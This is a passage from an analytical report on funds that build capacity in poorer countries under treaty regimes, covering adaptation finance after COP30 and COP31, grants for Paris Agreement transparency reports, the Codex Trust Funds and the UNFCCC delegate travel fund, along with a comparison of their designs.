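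Antigua's record is the strongest evidence against the claim that very small states cannot manage direct access, and its work also served two neighbours. The record fits the argument about learning, since each grant gave the department experience it could use in the next application. It does not show whether the department would keep its staff if the grants stopped. Grants pay for project staff, so an institution that wins them repeatedly may look permanent while depending on the next approval. The ozone offices have the same weakness, though their renewals are close to automatic.

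The defenders also argue that the share of money going through national institutions is the wrong measure of success. In 2016 the GCF gave Tuvalu US$36 million for coastal protection, nearly as much as the country's annual economic output, and the UN Development Programme managed it. The project created raised land on Funafuti that protects people whether or not a Tuvaluan office could have run the contract, just as the farmers of Unguja are free of the tsetse fly whoever runs the laboratory. Tuvalu has few officials, so insisting on national management might only have delayed the work.

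This is a fair defence of using international agencies for urgent construction, but it does not justify counting such a project as capacity building or explain why 38 institutions went through accreditation for nothing. If a fund expects an international agency to keep doing the work for the foreseeable future, it would be kinder not to ask a small government to spend years qualifying.

### Belém and the missing number

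In 2021 rich countries promised to double their 2019 adaptation finance to about US$40 billion by 2025. At the climate conference in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, governments called for efforts to triple adaptation finance by 2035. This call, in the conference's main political text, the Global Mutirão, does not bind any particular donor or specify a baseline for the tripling.

Tripling adaptation finance would provide as little as US$85 billion a year if measured from the 2024 flow, or US$120 billion if measured from the US$40 billion promise. UNEP's 2026 report, published on 4 November, put the 2024 flow at US$28.2–31.7 billion, about a billion more than the year before, and the need at US$305 billion a year by 2035. UNEP calculated that tripling would cover only 20–29% of the need, according to Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026). These percentages account for inflation.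 The US$305 billion is in today's prices, and with inflation at 3% a year it would be about US$420 billion by 2035, of which US$85–120 billion is 20–29%.

In 2025 UNEP expected donors to miss the older promise of US$40 billion, but a year later it thought they might still reach it, because the development banks had probably lent much more in 2025. The final figures are not yet available. Adaptation finance from one developing country to another grew from US$3.8 billion in 2019 to US$9.6 billion in 2024.

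Developing countries wanted the next conference, COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye, to turn the call into a numerical target, but it did not. Eco-Business' *COP31 draft retains adaptation finance pledge* reported that a draft of the main political text, the proposed "Antalya pact", kept the pledge to scale up adaptation finance but dropped the US$120 billion figure. The last version, dated 2 a.m. on 22 November, repeated UNEP's estimate of the need and expressed concern about the gap (UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026)).

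Governments did not adopt that version either. The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), which noted that the text lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of rich countries' negotiating positions, and report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on money. On either account, adaptation finance did not cause the pact to fail, and the tripling call from Belém stands unchanged, without a baseline, a yearly path or a share for each donor. Governments also failed to agree on guidance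 to the GEF, which runs the Least Developed Countries Fund.

### What Antalya adopted on the Adaptation Fund

Governments adopted a separate decision on how to move the Adaptation Fund fully to the Paris Agreement. The fund was created under the Kyoto Protocol, the older climate treaty, and negotiators had failed for two years to agree on the move. Power Shift Africa's *COP31 resolves the Transition of the Adaptation Fund* describes a board of 17 members, with 10 or 11 seats for developing countries. The board can now finish the legal arrangements for receiving income from the Paris Agreement's carbon market.

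Income from carbon credits is the Adaptation Fund's main protection against donors who change their minds. Under Kyoto, the fund received and sold 2% of the credits that developing countries earned for cutting emissions. This raised a little over US$200 million in total, but the price of the credits collapsed around 2012. The fund will receive 5% of the credits from the Paris Agreement's central market, though no money has arrived yet. At US$10 a credit, the market would have to issue 600 million credits a year for the fund to reach its annual target of US$300 million from this source alone.

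Donors pledged US$50.2 million to the Adaptation Fund at COP31 in Antalya, a sixth of the yearly target and the lowest amount on record. Spain pledged US$27.8 million, Germany US$11.1 million, and Ireland, Belgium, Portugal and Estonia the rest. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Italy and Australia pledged nothing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31’s Adaptation Fund receives lackluster support from wealthy nations*. In the fund's announcement, *Adaptation Fund Mobilizes $50 Million*, Lee (2026) notes that the contributors stressed how urgent the demand was.

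Power Shift Africa, a think tank that campaigns for more finance, puts the demand for projects at US$1.9–2.9 billion and the money available for grants at US$455 million. The fund has done the most to let national institutions run their own projects, but this money would pay for about 45 new ones at the US$10 million limit, fewer than one for every three developing countries. The Antalya decision invites developed countries to contribute in addition to the carbon credits but does not mention the shortfall.

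## Paying for national climate reports

Members of the Paris Agreement check one another by reading national reports, not by sending inspectors, so the system depends on each government's ability to count its own emissions. Richer countries pay for much of this work in poorer ones, but they almost always fund one report at a time.

### What a report contains

Members must submit biennial transparency reports. The first was due by 31 December 2024 and the second is due by 31 December 2026. *Transparency Outlook*, a presentation for the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC), sets out which parts of the reports are compulsory (Icmeli 2026).

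| Part of the report | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of greenhouse gas emissions | Required | Required, with flexibility |
| Progress towards the national climate target | Required | Required, with flexibility |
| Climate impacts and adaptation | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Support given to other countries | Required | Optional |
| Support needed and received | Not applicable | Encouraged |

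The inventory is usually the most technical part. Its basic method is to multiply an activity by an emission factor. For example, a country with 2 million beef cattle that uses the standard factor for Africa, 31 kilograms of methane per animal per year, would report 62,000 tonnes of methane, which warms the climate about as much as 1.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the last livestock census is ten years old and the herd has since grown to 2.6 million, the true figure is 30% higher. And if herders switch to feed that produces less methane, the inventory will not show the reduction until somebody measures a national factor. The inventory team has to repeat the calculation for fuel, cement, rice fields, landfills and forests, using figures from offices that mostly collect them for other reasons.

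Developing countries that lack the capacity to follow the full rules can use easier ones. They may, for example, report three gases instead of seven, or use data that are three years old instead of two. Each government decides whether it needs a concession, and reviewers may not challenge that decision, but the government has to name the capacity it lacks and estimate when that capacity will improve. The least developed countries and small island states can choose when and how much to report.

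### The review and the public session

After a country submits its report, a team of government-nominated experts spends a week checking it. They ask the national team questions, look for inconsistencies and list improvements and training needs. They do not judge whether the country's climate target is adequate, and they examine the adaptation chapter only if the government asks. Over 300 experts took part in the first 50 reviews, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency*.

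The country then presents its report at a UN climate meeting, where other governments question it. Only 12 members had done so by the end of 2025. The Center for Global Sustainability's *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, published in October 2026, found the expert reviews constructive but said that governments and campaign groups had given the public sessions far less attention than the treaty's designers envisioned. The brief's lead author, Trigg Talley, is a former US climate negotiator.

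The review does not establish who wrote a report, so a consultant's inventory can pass as easily as one by civil servants, and may well be better. The questions come closer to testing what the government itself can do, since a consultant whose contract has ended may not be there to answer them. But grants have gone mainly to writing the reports. Many developing countries told the secretariat that they had received little support to prepare for the review or the public session, according to UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026).

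### Who has reported

The table gives the number of first reports at four dates.

| Date | All members | Developing countries | Least developed countries and small islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 90 | 58 | 13 |
| March 2026 | 130 | 88 | 25 |
| June 2026 | no figure | 91 | 27 |
| November 2026 | 140 | no figure | no figure |

The January figures come from UNFCCC's *90 Parties Submit First Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025). The November total comes from the last draft of the failed Antalya pact, which also listed 112 completed reviews and 80 members that had taken part in a public session. The draft has no official standing, but its numbers are plausible. The Center for Global Sustainability had counted 138 reports a month earlier, and the secretariat had planned 32 reviews for the first quarter of 2026 alone.

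Most states that have not reported are poorer ones. By June, 27 least developed and small island states had reported, about a third of that group. When the total stood at 110, 38% of African members had reported, compared with 61% in Latin America and the Caribbean and 70% in Eastern Europe, according to UNFCCC's *BTR Review Newsletter*.

Few of the missing reports breach the treaty. *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (UNFCCC, 2026) records the committee's finding in July that just 14 members had not submitted everything they were obliged to. About 55 members had sent no report by November, so at least 40 of them must have been using the freedom that the rules give the poorest and smallest members. That freedom is humane, but it makes the count hard to interpret, because the count does not distinguish governments that cannot compile an inventory from those that could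 but preferred not to.

### Gaps in the data

The Consultative Group of Experts, which advises developing countries on their reports, compiled the problems that 157 of them described in their latest submissions. According to UNFCCC's *Problems, constraints, lessons learned and capacity-building needs in preparing national communications* (2026), 149 of the 157 reported at least one difficulty with their emissions inventory. The most common was a lack of good data, followed by a lack of people who could apply the methods, then weak arrangements for collecting figures. Governments described missing years, incomplete coverage of whole sectors, and inventories that relied on standard factors or an expert's best guess.

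Data problems made up 48% of the inventory difficulties reported by the least developed countries and small islands, and 42% of those reported by other developing countries. These similar shares don't mean that the problems were equally serious. For example, a country with no livestock census and a country whose census lacks a detailed breakdown would each count as having one problem.

The experts also used reviewers' findings, but by the end of May 2026 the secretariat had published only 17 reviews of developing countries' transparency reports. The early reviews covered countries such as Guyana, Panama and South Africa, which are far from the poorest, and the reviewers identified much the same needs in each. Information about the poorest states' data therefore comes mainly from the states themselves.

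Some of the gaps have legal causes. UNFCCC's June synthesis of governments' views noted that in some countries the laws requiring other ministries to supply data regularly are weak or do not exist. An inventory officer may then depend on a friendly contact in the energy ministry and have to find a new one when that person leaves. Small islands complained that the reporting software suits large emitters and takes up a lot of tiny teams' time while producing little information.

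### A grant for each report

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for the reports through two kinds of grant. The first covers the preparation of individual reports. By late 2025 the GEF had given US$116 million to 115 countries for their transparency reports and was considering another US$49 million for 33 countries (GEF). The second comes through the Capacity-building Initiative for Transparency, which governments created alongside the Paris Agreement to strengthen the institutions that prepare the reports. It pays for training, databases and agreements between ministries, and had approved US$188 million for 104 projects in 98 countries, or about US$1.8 million per project. Between its seventh and eighth funding periods, the GEF raised the amount set aside for reporting from US$110 million to US$145 million, and for the Initiative from US$55 million to US$75 million (GEF).

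The report grants average about US$1 million per country. If each covers two reports, or four years, that is US$250,000 a year, two and a half times what the Multilateral Fund pays on average for a national ozone office. The comparison shows that the grants could pay a small team continuously if the money arrived without gaps, but not that they are generous, because an inventory takes much more work than an ozone report.

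Money for the next report often arrives too late to keep the staff who worked on the last one. A government normally applies through an agency such as the UN Development Programme, and many governments told the secretariat that the procedures were complex and slow enough to disrupt their reports. Suppose a ministry hires two analysts on a grant that ends when it submits its report in December 2026. It applies for another grant, and the money arrives in March 2028. By then one analyst works for a UN agency and the other for a bank. The next report is due in nine months, which is hardly enough time to recruit and train replacements, while a foreign consultant who has done ten inventories could finish in four. Hiring the consultant is sensible, but it leaves the ministry with nobody who can start the report due in 2030.

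This example is invented, but its parts match what governments reported. According to the UNFCCC synthesis, more than 20 said they relied heavily on international consultants, particularly for compiling inventories and projecting future emissions. More than 20 also said they depended on a few trained people and could lose their expertise if they left. Some linked this problem directly to their grants and asked for easier access to money so that they would not lose staff during funding gaps.

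Modelling a country's emissions to 2040 is specialised work that a small state needs only once every two years, so hiring a consultant makes more sense than employing somebody full-time. But if the consultant also keeps the spreadsheets and the reasons for choosing each emission factor, the next consultant may choose differently, and then nobody can tell whether emissions changed or only the method did. A contract that requires the consultant to hand over the working files, and to compile at least one sector with an official, would cost little extra.

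The GEF has started to offer longer grants. A single grant can now cover two transparency reports and one national communication, an older kind of climate report (UNFCCC, 2025). That could roughly double the length of the contract a ministry can offer an analyst. At COP30 in Belém, governments also told the GEF that its procedures should prevent funding gaps between reports and keep national staff in place (text reproduced by Gender Climate Tracker).

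### What a permanently paid team would change

The alternative is to give reporting teams small renewable grants, like those for ozone offices. Giving US$150,000 a year to each of the 76 or so least developed and small island states would cost about US$11.4 million a year. The GEF set aside US$220 million for reporting and the Initiative together in its eighth funding period, or US$55 million a year, so the grants would use about a fifth of that. The rest could pay for forest surveys, software and specialists.

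An officer with a secure post can collect data in the months between reports, and that work largely determines the quality of an inventory. She can also answer the reviewers and, before the next report, correct the faults they found. Donors should expect to pay the salaries for as long as they want the reports, as with the ozone offices.

Donors reasonably worry that governments would stop paying for posts they now fund themselves. Climate reporting also involves less routine work than running an ozone office, where import licences arrive all year. Rich countries and a few others, such as Kazakhstan and Ukraine, produce an inventory every year, which keeps a team busy. As of 20 May 2026, all the inventories on UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* page came from members that produce one every year. In a very small state, one officer could handle reports for several treaties, or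 a regional body such as SPREP could employ an inventory team for its members.

### Has the Initiative worked?

Many governments called support from the Initiative and the other channels essential to their first reports, but they were unlikely to say otherwise to a secretariat whose meetings decide on future support. The number of reports is not much better evidence. Nearly every developing country receives a grant, so there are few unfunded countries to compare them with, and those that apply early may be better organised.

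Evaluators have examined several projects after they closed. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Terminal Evaluation Validation form* (2023) covers a project in Kenya led by the non-governmental organisation Conservation International. FAO (2023) assessed the UN food agency's first group of projects, and UNEP (2021) assessed an international platform for coordinating the Initiative, which ran from 2017 to 2019. Evaluations made as a project closes come too early to show whether the staff it trained will still be there one or two reports later.

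One government asked for an assessment of how well existing support had worked, and some others said they had few ways to track whether training was effective. The secretariat could use the second round of reports to find out cheaply, by asking each country how many of the people who compiled its first inventory also worked on the second, and how many of them were on the government's payroll.

### Chile's inventory team

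Chile published its first national communication in 1999 and its second in 2011. Outside consultants and research institutes did much of the work on the early inventories, sector by sector, so the results were hard to combine or compare over time. Chile later moved this work from consultants to its own team.

In 2012 Chile's environment ministry set up a national inventory system, SNICHILE. A small team in the ministry plans the work and assembles the results. The energy ministry calculates emissions from fuel, agricultural bodies handle farms and forests, and the environment ministry covers industry and waste. They all follow the same two-year plan, so work on the next inventory begins soon after the last one ends. Between 2014 and 2022 Chile submitted five biennial update reports, the predecessors of today's transparency reports. The 2022 climate law gave the system a legal basis, which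 protects it better than an agreement among officials. The ministry has also coordinated a network of Latin American inventory teams, much as UNEP does for ozone officers.

Chile passes two parts of the test for technical capacity, since national staff do the work and international experts have reviewed the results. It is less clear whether Chile passes the third part, which is whether the work would continue without outside money, because the GEF kept helping to pay for the reports. But the grants supported a system that the government already ran, so a late payment was less likely to make staff leave.

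The new team explains only part of the improvement. Governments had agreed in 2010 that developing countries should report every two years, so Chile would probably have reported more often anyway. Chile was also much richer than most recipients and had joined the OECD that year. A least developed country could copy the division of work among ministries and the rolling two-year plan at little cost, and could pass a similar law. It would have more trouble paying the salaries, which current grants do least to cover.

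## Paying for attendance: the Codex Trust Fund and travel funds

Governments also have to send people to the meetings where members write a regime's rules, and several funds pay for delegates from poorer countries to attend. For twelve years, the Codex Trust Fund, which served a food standards body, mainly paid for travel. A second fund of the same name then tried to set up offices in the delegates' home countries.

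### How a food standard affects trade

The Codex Alimentarius, Latin for "food code", is a collection of food standards, guidelines and codes of practice. Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), run the commission of governments that adopts them. The standards are voluntary, but a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement has treated them as the international benchmark since 1995. An importing country that applies the Codex limit for a pesticide is fairly safe from legal challenge, but one that sets a stricter limit may have to justify it scientifically.

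In 1995 the commission adopted safety limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. About 150 governments were members, so more than half did not vote, and five more votes against the limits would have defeated them. The United States and Canada relied on the limits in a WTO case against the European Union's ban on hormone-treated beef. The EU lost in 1998 because it had not backed its stricter rule with a proper risk assessment.

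The commission now decides almost everything by consensus and treats silence as agreement, so an absent government in effect accepts the draft. Poorer members also depend more on Codex texts. In a 2024 survey of 134 members, poorer countries reported using the texts heavily, while rich countries often used them as secondary references (Food Safety News, *Codex survey shows overall support but areas to improve*, 2025).

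### Who attended

Member countries host the committees that draft Codex standards, and each government pays for its own delegates. For a 2010 FAO review, *Options for enhancing developing country participation in Codex and IPPC activities*, Slorach, Kedera and colleagues studied attendance and visited ten countries in Africa and Latin America. The table gives the share of each group's members that attended.

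| Type of meeting | Industrialised members | Developing members |
|---|---|---|
| General committees, 2000–2003 | 60–70% | 17% |
| General committees, 2006–2008 | 60–70% | 25–27% |
| Meat hygiene and milk committees, 2000–2008 | 50–65% | mostly under 15% |
| Separate working groups, 2008 | 30–45% | under 10% |

Developing countries' attendance was lowest in the working groups, which prepare texts for the committees. By the time a draft reaches the full commission, where developing countries have a large majority, most technical choices have been made. Slorach and colleagues therefore concluded that developing countries had a large part in making decisions but a much smaller one in shaping them.

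Lack of money was only one reason countries missed meetings. Officials also described slow travel clearance, late translations of documents, and too few staff who could negotiate in English. Some ministers did not know that Codex standards had any connection to trade law.

### Twelve years of plane tickets

FAO and WHO launched the first Codex Trust Fund in 2003. They sought US$40 million over 12 years to help 120 countries send officials to meetings, Just Food reported. The fund started work in March 2004, after donors had given the first US$500,000, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *FAO/WHO Trust Fund for Enhanced Participation in Codex*. By the end of 2009 it had received US$9.3 million, less than half the US$20 million needed in six years to stay on pace for the target.

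The Codex Trust Fund had paid for 1,168 participants from 129 countries, at no more than US$8,000 each. By 2015 the total had reached 2,359, and more than 1,100 people had attended courses and workshops, according to Codex Alimentarius' *FAO/WHO Codex Trust Fund*.

The fund probably explains most of the rise in attendance between 2003 and 2008. It paid for nearly 200 participants a year, an average of 10 to 13 per meeting across 15 to 20 meetings. Attendance at the general committees rose by a similar amount, roughly a dozen more developing countries per meeting. The comparison is approximate because the fund did not spread its delegates evenly and some governments would have sent somebody anyway.

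A country's Codex contact point, the office that deals with the commission, had to submit the application, ranking the meetings by importance and naming the delegates. Each delegate had to send a report within a month of returning, and a country with missing reports could not apply for the following year. These rules cost the fund almost nothing and gave governments a reason to keep the contact point working.

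### What the delegates could not bring

The fund had three aims: to bring more countries to Codex meetings, to have them arrive with prepared national positions, and to have them supply scientific data. Slorach and colleagues judged that by 2010 it had achieved the first, made some progress on the second, and achieved little on the third. Their criticism on the third aim is more believable because they were consultants working for one of the two agencies that ran the fund.

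A delegate who attends every session still needs data, because committees set many limits by looking at test results from food on sale. Suppose a committee wants no more than about 5% of traded peanuts to fail its limit for aflatoxin, a poison that mould produces. Rich countries submit 900 results, of which 27 (3%) are above 10 micrograms per kilogram, so the committee adopts 10 as the limit. In a humid country that submitted nothing, 20% of the crop is above that level. If it had sent 300 results, 60 would have failed, the overall rate would have been 87 out of 1,200, or about 7%, and the committee would have had a reason to consider a higher limit.

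Supplying data requires laboratories and people who can take proper samples, and the first fund did not pay for either. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *FAO/WHO Project and Trust Fund for Enhanced Participation in Codex*, some members were already asking in 2005 for the money to support other activities as well.

Written comments cost much less than travel, but many officials believed that committees ignored comments from countries that were not there to defend them. Slorach and colleagues suspected that some of these officials were disappointed at losing the argument. They still recommended that FAO and WHO require chairs to properly consider comments from absent members.

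Many countries also kept changing their delegates. The consultants described this rotation as "expected", probably because a trip abroad with a daily allowance is a benefit that colleagues like to share. The test-ban treaty's body planned to rotate its funded experts every two years, but a Codex delegate might attend only once. A newcomer who spends the first session learning the procedure contributes little if someone else attends the next.

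### When support ended

Support from the fund was meant to be temporary. Richer recipients had to match it with their own money, and each country "graduated" after a transitional period and received no more. Latin American governments complained that these rules were unfair to their region. In 2010, 10 of the region's 14 eligible countries were in the highest income group, which had the lowest priority for support, while only 4 of Africa's 46 were. There were 116 eligible countries in total. The rules were reasonable if income predicts whether a government will pay for delegates, but small Latin American countries depended heavily on the fund to attend.

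There is little evidence on how many countries kept attending after they graduated. The consultants asked FAO and WHO to watch whether matched funding reduced attendance and to change the rule if it did. A final evaluation ran from June 2014 to February 2015 (WHO, 2025), but the fund was still operating then, so the evaluators could at most study countries that had already graduated.

The International Plant Protection Convention, a sister body of Codex that sets standards against plant pests, had its own trust fund for travel. With that support, Benin, Burkina Faso, Ghana and Mali attended the convention's main annual meeting every year from 2007 to 2009. They were also supposed to attend regional workshops that reviewed draft standards, but Burkina Faso missed the 2008 workshop and Mali missed those of 2008 and 2009, in each case for lack of funding. Four countries over three years cannot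 prove much, but at least in these cases, regular attendance at the funded meetings did not lead governments to pay for travel to the workshops themselves.

Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Chile, which export a lot of food, took an active part in many Codex committees, and Brazil set up a domestic working group for each committee. Governments that see a financial interest in the outcome usually find the money to send delegates.

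### The second fund

In January 2016 FAO and WHO opened a successor to the Codex Trust Fund that supported national institutions instead of travel. Governments competed for the money, applying alone or in groups, and a technical group reviewed their applications. Successful applicants received funding for up to three years. FAO and WHO planned to run the new fund for 12 years at US$3.3 million a year, enough to support each eligible country at least once.

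The first four recipients were Ghana, Kyrgyzstan, Madagascar and Senegal. Food Safety News' *Codex Trust Fund applications open for third round* (2018) reported that the support helped them create a website and a procedural manual, train members of their national Codex committees and turn Codex standards into national law. Ten more countries followed in the second round, including Burkina Faso, which had rarely attended Codex meetings a decade earlier.

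In all, the fund started 43 projects involving 62 countries. Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund* credits them with more proposals, better-prepared national positions and more data from poorer members, but gives no figures for these. Most reports of specific successes come from country stories that the fund's own managers published. Bhutan, working with Nepal and India, led work on a standard for large cardamom, a spice all three grow, according to Codex Alimentarius' *CTF / Strengthening food safety through global collaboration*. The Maldives adopted its first food safety act, Codex Alimentarius reported in April 2026.

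The cardamom standard is better evidence of technical capacity than the law, because other governments had to accept the group's work. A law can be an important step, but it is easy to pass one without being able to enforce it, and the Maldives still needs inspectors and a laboratory for enforcement. Websites and manuals also go out of date unless somebody maintains them. In 2010 Slorach and colleagues found that African governments were making little use of their shared Codex website and had repeatedly failed to update its list of experts.

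The second fund ran out of money before anyone could see whether its projects would last. By September 2025 it could not start new projects and had paused several active ones, according to Food Safety News' *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice* (2025). WHO was losing donors, and the funding shortage also forced it to postpone an evaluation of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, by Codex's expert advisers. In November the commission's executive committee noted that the fund was closing and recommended asking members to consider other ways of supporting eligible countries (Codex Alimentarius' *CCEXEC89 / The Executive Committee sets the stage for the Commission*).

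The second Codex Trust Fund relied entirely on donors and closed about two years early, so some governments lost support partway through a project that was meant to make them self-sufficient. FAO told its members that the Standards and Trade Development Facility, a partnership that pays for food safety and plant and animal health projects in poorer countries, could not replace a fund designed to strengthen national Codex institutions (STDF 2026).

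### The climate convention's travel fund

The UN climate convention has a voluntary fund that helps poorer countries send delegates to its negotiations. It aims to pay for at least one person from each eligible country, and a second from the least developed countries and small island states. UNFCCC (2005) reported that the fund could not guarantee either, because contributions had fallen in 2002–2003 and it could support fewer people.

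China and Nigeria each registered more than 700 people for the 2025 conference in Belém. Many people with a national badge never negotiate, and delegation size does not simply follow wealth, as Nigeria's example shows. But a country with two negotiators is at a disadvantage. If six groups meet at once, the two can follow only a third of the talks, and no one can relieve them when a session runs through the night.

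Contributions often arrive too late to be of much use. The 2026 mid-year session in Bonn opened on 8 June, but by 15 May the fund had received only about US$50,000 for the year, according to UNFCCC's *Status of contributions and fees as at 15 May 2026* (2026). By 30 June, twelve days after the session closed, the total was US$1.89 million, all from Australia, Austria and Germany (UNFCCC (2026)). If a delegate costs US$5,000, sending two people from each of the roughly 76 least developed and small island states would cost about US$760,000. The year's contributions were more than enough for that, but delegates need visas and tickets weeks in advance. The secretariat may have had funds left over from 2025, so the late payments do not prove that anyone missed the session.

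The fund also depends on very few donors. It had received US$5 million by late October 2024, according to UNFCCC's *Status of contributions and fees as at 25 October 2024* (2024), but only US$2.14 million by late August 2025, two-thirds of it from Denmark (UNFCCC, 2025). In 2024 Azerbaijan, which hosted that year's conference, offered to pay for four delegates from each of 40 small island states, although its own diplomats qualify for the fund.

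Late compulsory contributions also cause problems. The Japan Times (2024) reported that the UN climate secretariat was short of at least €57 million in 2024, nearly half of what it needed for the year. It cut the opening hours of its headquarters and cancelled that year's regional "climate weeks", according to Gulf Today's *Budget shortfall hits UN climate body* (2024). Those events were probably the cheapest for many poorer delegations to reach.

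### The case for paying the fare

The case for funding travel is strong. FAO told Latin American governments that attending in person was the only way to interact with other delegations and take part in decisions as they developed. Electronic working groups have since weakened that claim, and Zambia used support from the second Codex fund to train officials to use the online tools. But delegates still settle many difficult points in informal talks outside the meeting room, and an absent government cannot object when the chair asks whether everyone agrees.

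The fares also cost little compared with the harm a badly chosen limit can do to an export crop. Some countries used their seats to develop standards. Ghana, which the first fund supported, began revising the guidelines on supplementary foods for infants and young children in 2008. Paraguay started work on a sweetener and Brazil on Brazil nuts. Each wanted Codex to address a particular problem.

Repeated attendance gives people contacts and experience that a training course cannot. African officials told the consultants that they valued the dialogue with their counterparts. The European Capacity Building Initiative (ecbi), which has held informal seminars for climate negotiators from developing countries and Europe since 2005, rests on the same idea. Its annual report gives the aim as building trust, which is hard to measure, and ecbi has an interest in finding that the seminars work. Sansan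 Kambire, who was Burkina Faso's Codex contact point, later worked at FAO's regional office for Africa, so the region kept the expertise but the national office had to replace it, as happened with Tuvalu's environment director.

Even a well-prepared delegation can fail to get its way. In June 2025 India and China wanted higher limits for lead in spices, but the committee still forwarded the proposed limit of 2.5 milligrams per kilogram. A lone delegate from a small country has much less chance, especially against the EU, whose members agree on a common position in Brussels before each meeting. Latin American countries coordinate more cheaply. They exchange drafts online, then one delegate presents the shared position and several others speak in support. A travel fund can pay for those delegates to attend, but someone at home must first read the draft and work out what the country wants.

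## What the funds have in common and where they differ

One fund pays for plane tickets to Codex meetings and another for foam machines in refrigerator factories, but their designers had to settle many of the same questions. The table compares eight funds and programmes, and its last column gives each one's result on the test for technical capacity.

| Fund or programme | Type of money | Who decides | What it pays for | Who does the work | Precise duty and deadline? | Outside check? | Verdict |
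|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund (ozone) | Agreed shares, renewed every three years | Donors and recipients, with equal seats | Factory conversions, ozone offices, training | Firms and national offices, with agencies | Yes | Verifiers while payments last; air monitoring in some regions | Own staff, accepted data; nobody knows whether offices would outlast the grants |
| IAEA technical cooperation | Voluntary, with published shares | 35-member board | Equipment, experts, training | National teams with agency staff | No | Little after delivery | Real skill in some places; few measurements of whether it lasts |
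| Safeguards help | Mostly voluntary | The IAEA and donors | Courses, advice, software | Small national offices | Yes | Inspectors | Good in Cameroon; several others had signed but could not do the work |
| Test-ban stations | Compulsory, except for auxiliary stations | Member states | Building, running and repairs | Local operators with outside technicians | Yes, though the treaty is not in force | Vienna sees whether data arrive | Good stations; far fewer countries able to analyse the data |
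| Chemical weapons laboratories | Regular budget and donors | Member states | Training and exchanges | National laboratories | No duty to have a laboratory | Graded tests | One recent African designation, which lasted under two years |
| Adaptation funds | Voluntary pledges, some carbon credits | Boards, two of them with at least half the seats for recipients | Projects | Mostly international agencies | No | No common measure | Strong in Senegal and Antigua, weak in most of the poorest states |
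| Climate reporting grants | Voluntary, through the GEF | GEF council | Mainly one report at a time | Ministries and consultants | Yes, with exceptions for the poorest | Expert review | Good in Chile; many others depend on consultants |
| Codex Trust Funds | Voluntary | FAO and WHO | Travel, later national offices | Delegates and officials | No | None of recipients' skills | Better attendance; too little evidence of lasting skill |

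The four regimes with a precise duty all have an outside check, since an inspector or reviewer needs something definite to check. Dai emphasises that treaties gather information about compliance in very different ways. Nuclear safeguards are unusual in that the treaty's own organisation sends inspectors. Where nobody checks, a weak verdict may reflect poor evidence more than poor results. For example, most of the clinics that the IAEA equipped may still be working, but few people have gone back to look.

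### Permanent offices or short projects

The Multilateral Fund's steady grants let ozone officers stay long enough to learn the job, while climate reporting teams often break up between grants. This is good evidence for permanent offices when the work is ongoing, as it is with controlling imports or counting emissions. A short project suits a task that can be finished. Tanzania's short campaign against the tsetse fly on Unguja, for example, has brought lasting benefits.

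Unlike project teams that will soon break up, permanent offices also employ people with a stake in the treaty. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, list three motives for China's actions under the ozone treaty: the Fund's money, the wish to appear responsible and cooperative, and the main implementing agency's interest in gaining responsibilities and authority.

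ICF's 2012 evaluation praised the ozone offices but advised the parties to consider whether money for them would remain available, especially in countries that use very little of the controlled substances. This suggests that the evaluators did not expect those governments to take over the cost.

### Payment tied to results

China's sector-wide ozone agreements are the strongest evidence for paying by results, and World Bank lending is the main evidence against it. In *Why the "Results Agenda" Produces Few Results*, Buntaine, Buch and Parks (2014) collected 826 targets from 250 projects that spent money on environmental institutions and ended between 2003 and 2009. They sorted the targets into three types and checked in early 2013 whether governments were still meeting them.

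| Type of target | Example | Met during the project | Still met later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Ghana's environment agency has an office in all ten regions | 76% | 97% |
| Activity | Argentina regularly updates its forest inventory | 77% | 95% |
| Function | The share of water that Senegal's water company cannot account for | 70% | 59% |

One explanation is that a government chooses its target by multiplying its chance of success by the reward. Suppose that meeting a function target is worth 10 points, meeting a form target is worth 6 and failing is worth nothing. A strong ministry with an 80% chance of meeting the function target can expect 8 points from it, compared with 5.7 from a form target it has a 95% chance of meeting, so it chooses function. A weak ministry with chances of 30% and 90% can expect 3 points from function and 5.4 from form, so it chooses form. Bank staff have little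 reason to object, because successful projects help their careers.

Recipients of ozone money could not choose easier targets in this way, but they could exploit gaps in the Fund's rules. DeSombre (2000) reports in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that in 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The rules allowed this, but the committee refused, and after that countries seeking money for a plant had to show that their total use was falling.

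Governments kept nearly all (95%) of the activity targets, which deserve more attention than they usually get. This suggests that a fund could pay for a task that an office repeats every year, such as an inventory, which is harder than passing a law but easier than cleaning a river. The 95% is probably too high, however. The researchers found later information on only 347 of the 826 targets, mostly in public documents and news reports, which may not mention that an agency has quietly stopped doing something.

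### Equal votes

*The Multilateral Ozone Fund* (1999) describes the developing countries' equal voting power as an "almost revolutionary precedent" in relations between rich and poor countries. DeSombre argues that the double majority helped convince each side that the other could not control the Fund alone. It probably also made unwelcome decisions easier to accept. For example, the committee refused to pay for closing or converting any plant built after August 1995, which cost some recipients money. Because developing countries held half the seats, those recipients could hardly call it a donors' rule.

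The Green Climate Fund also gives recipients half the board seats, yet most of its long-accredited national institutions have no project. Equal votes on proposals do not fund the work of writing them. DeSombre also attributes much of the ozone fund's performance to its independent secretariat, which sent weak proposals back for revision before the committee saw them.

### The recipient's own share

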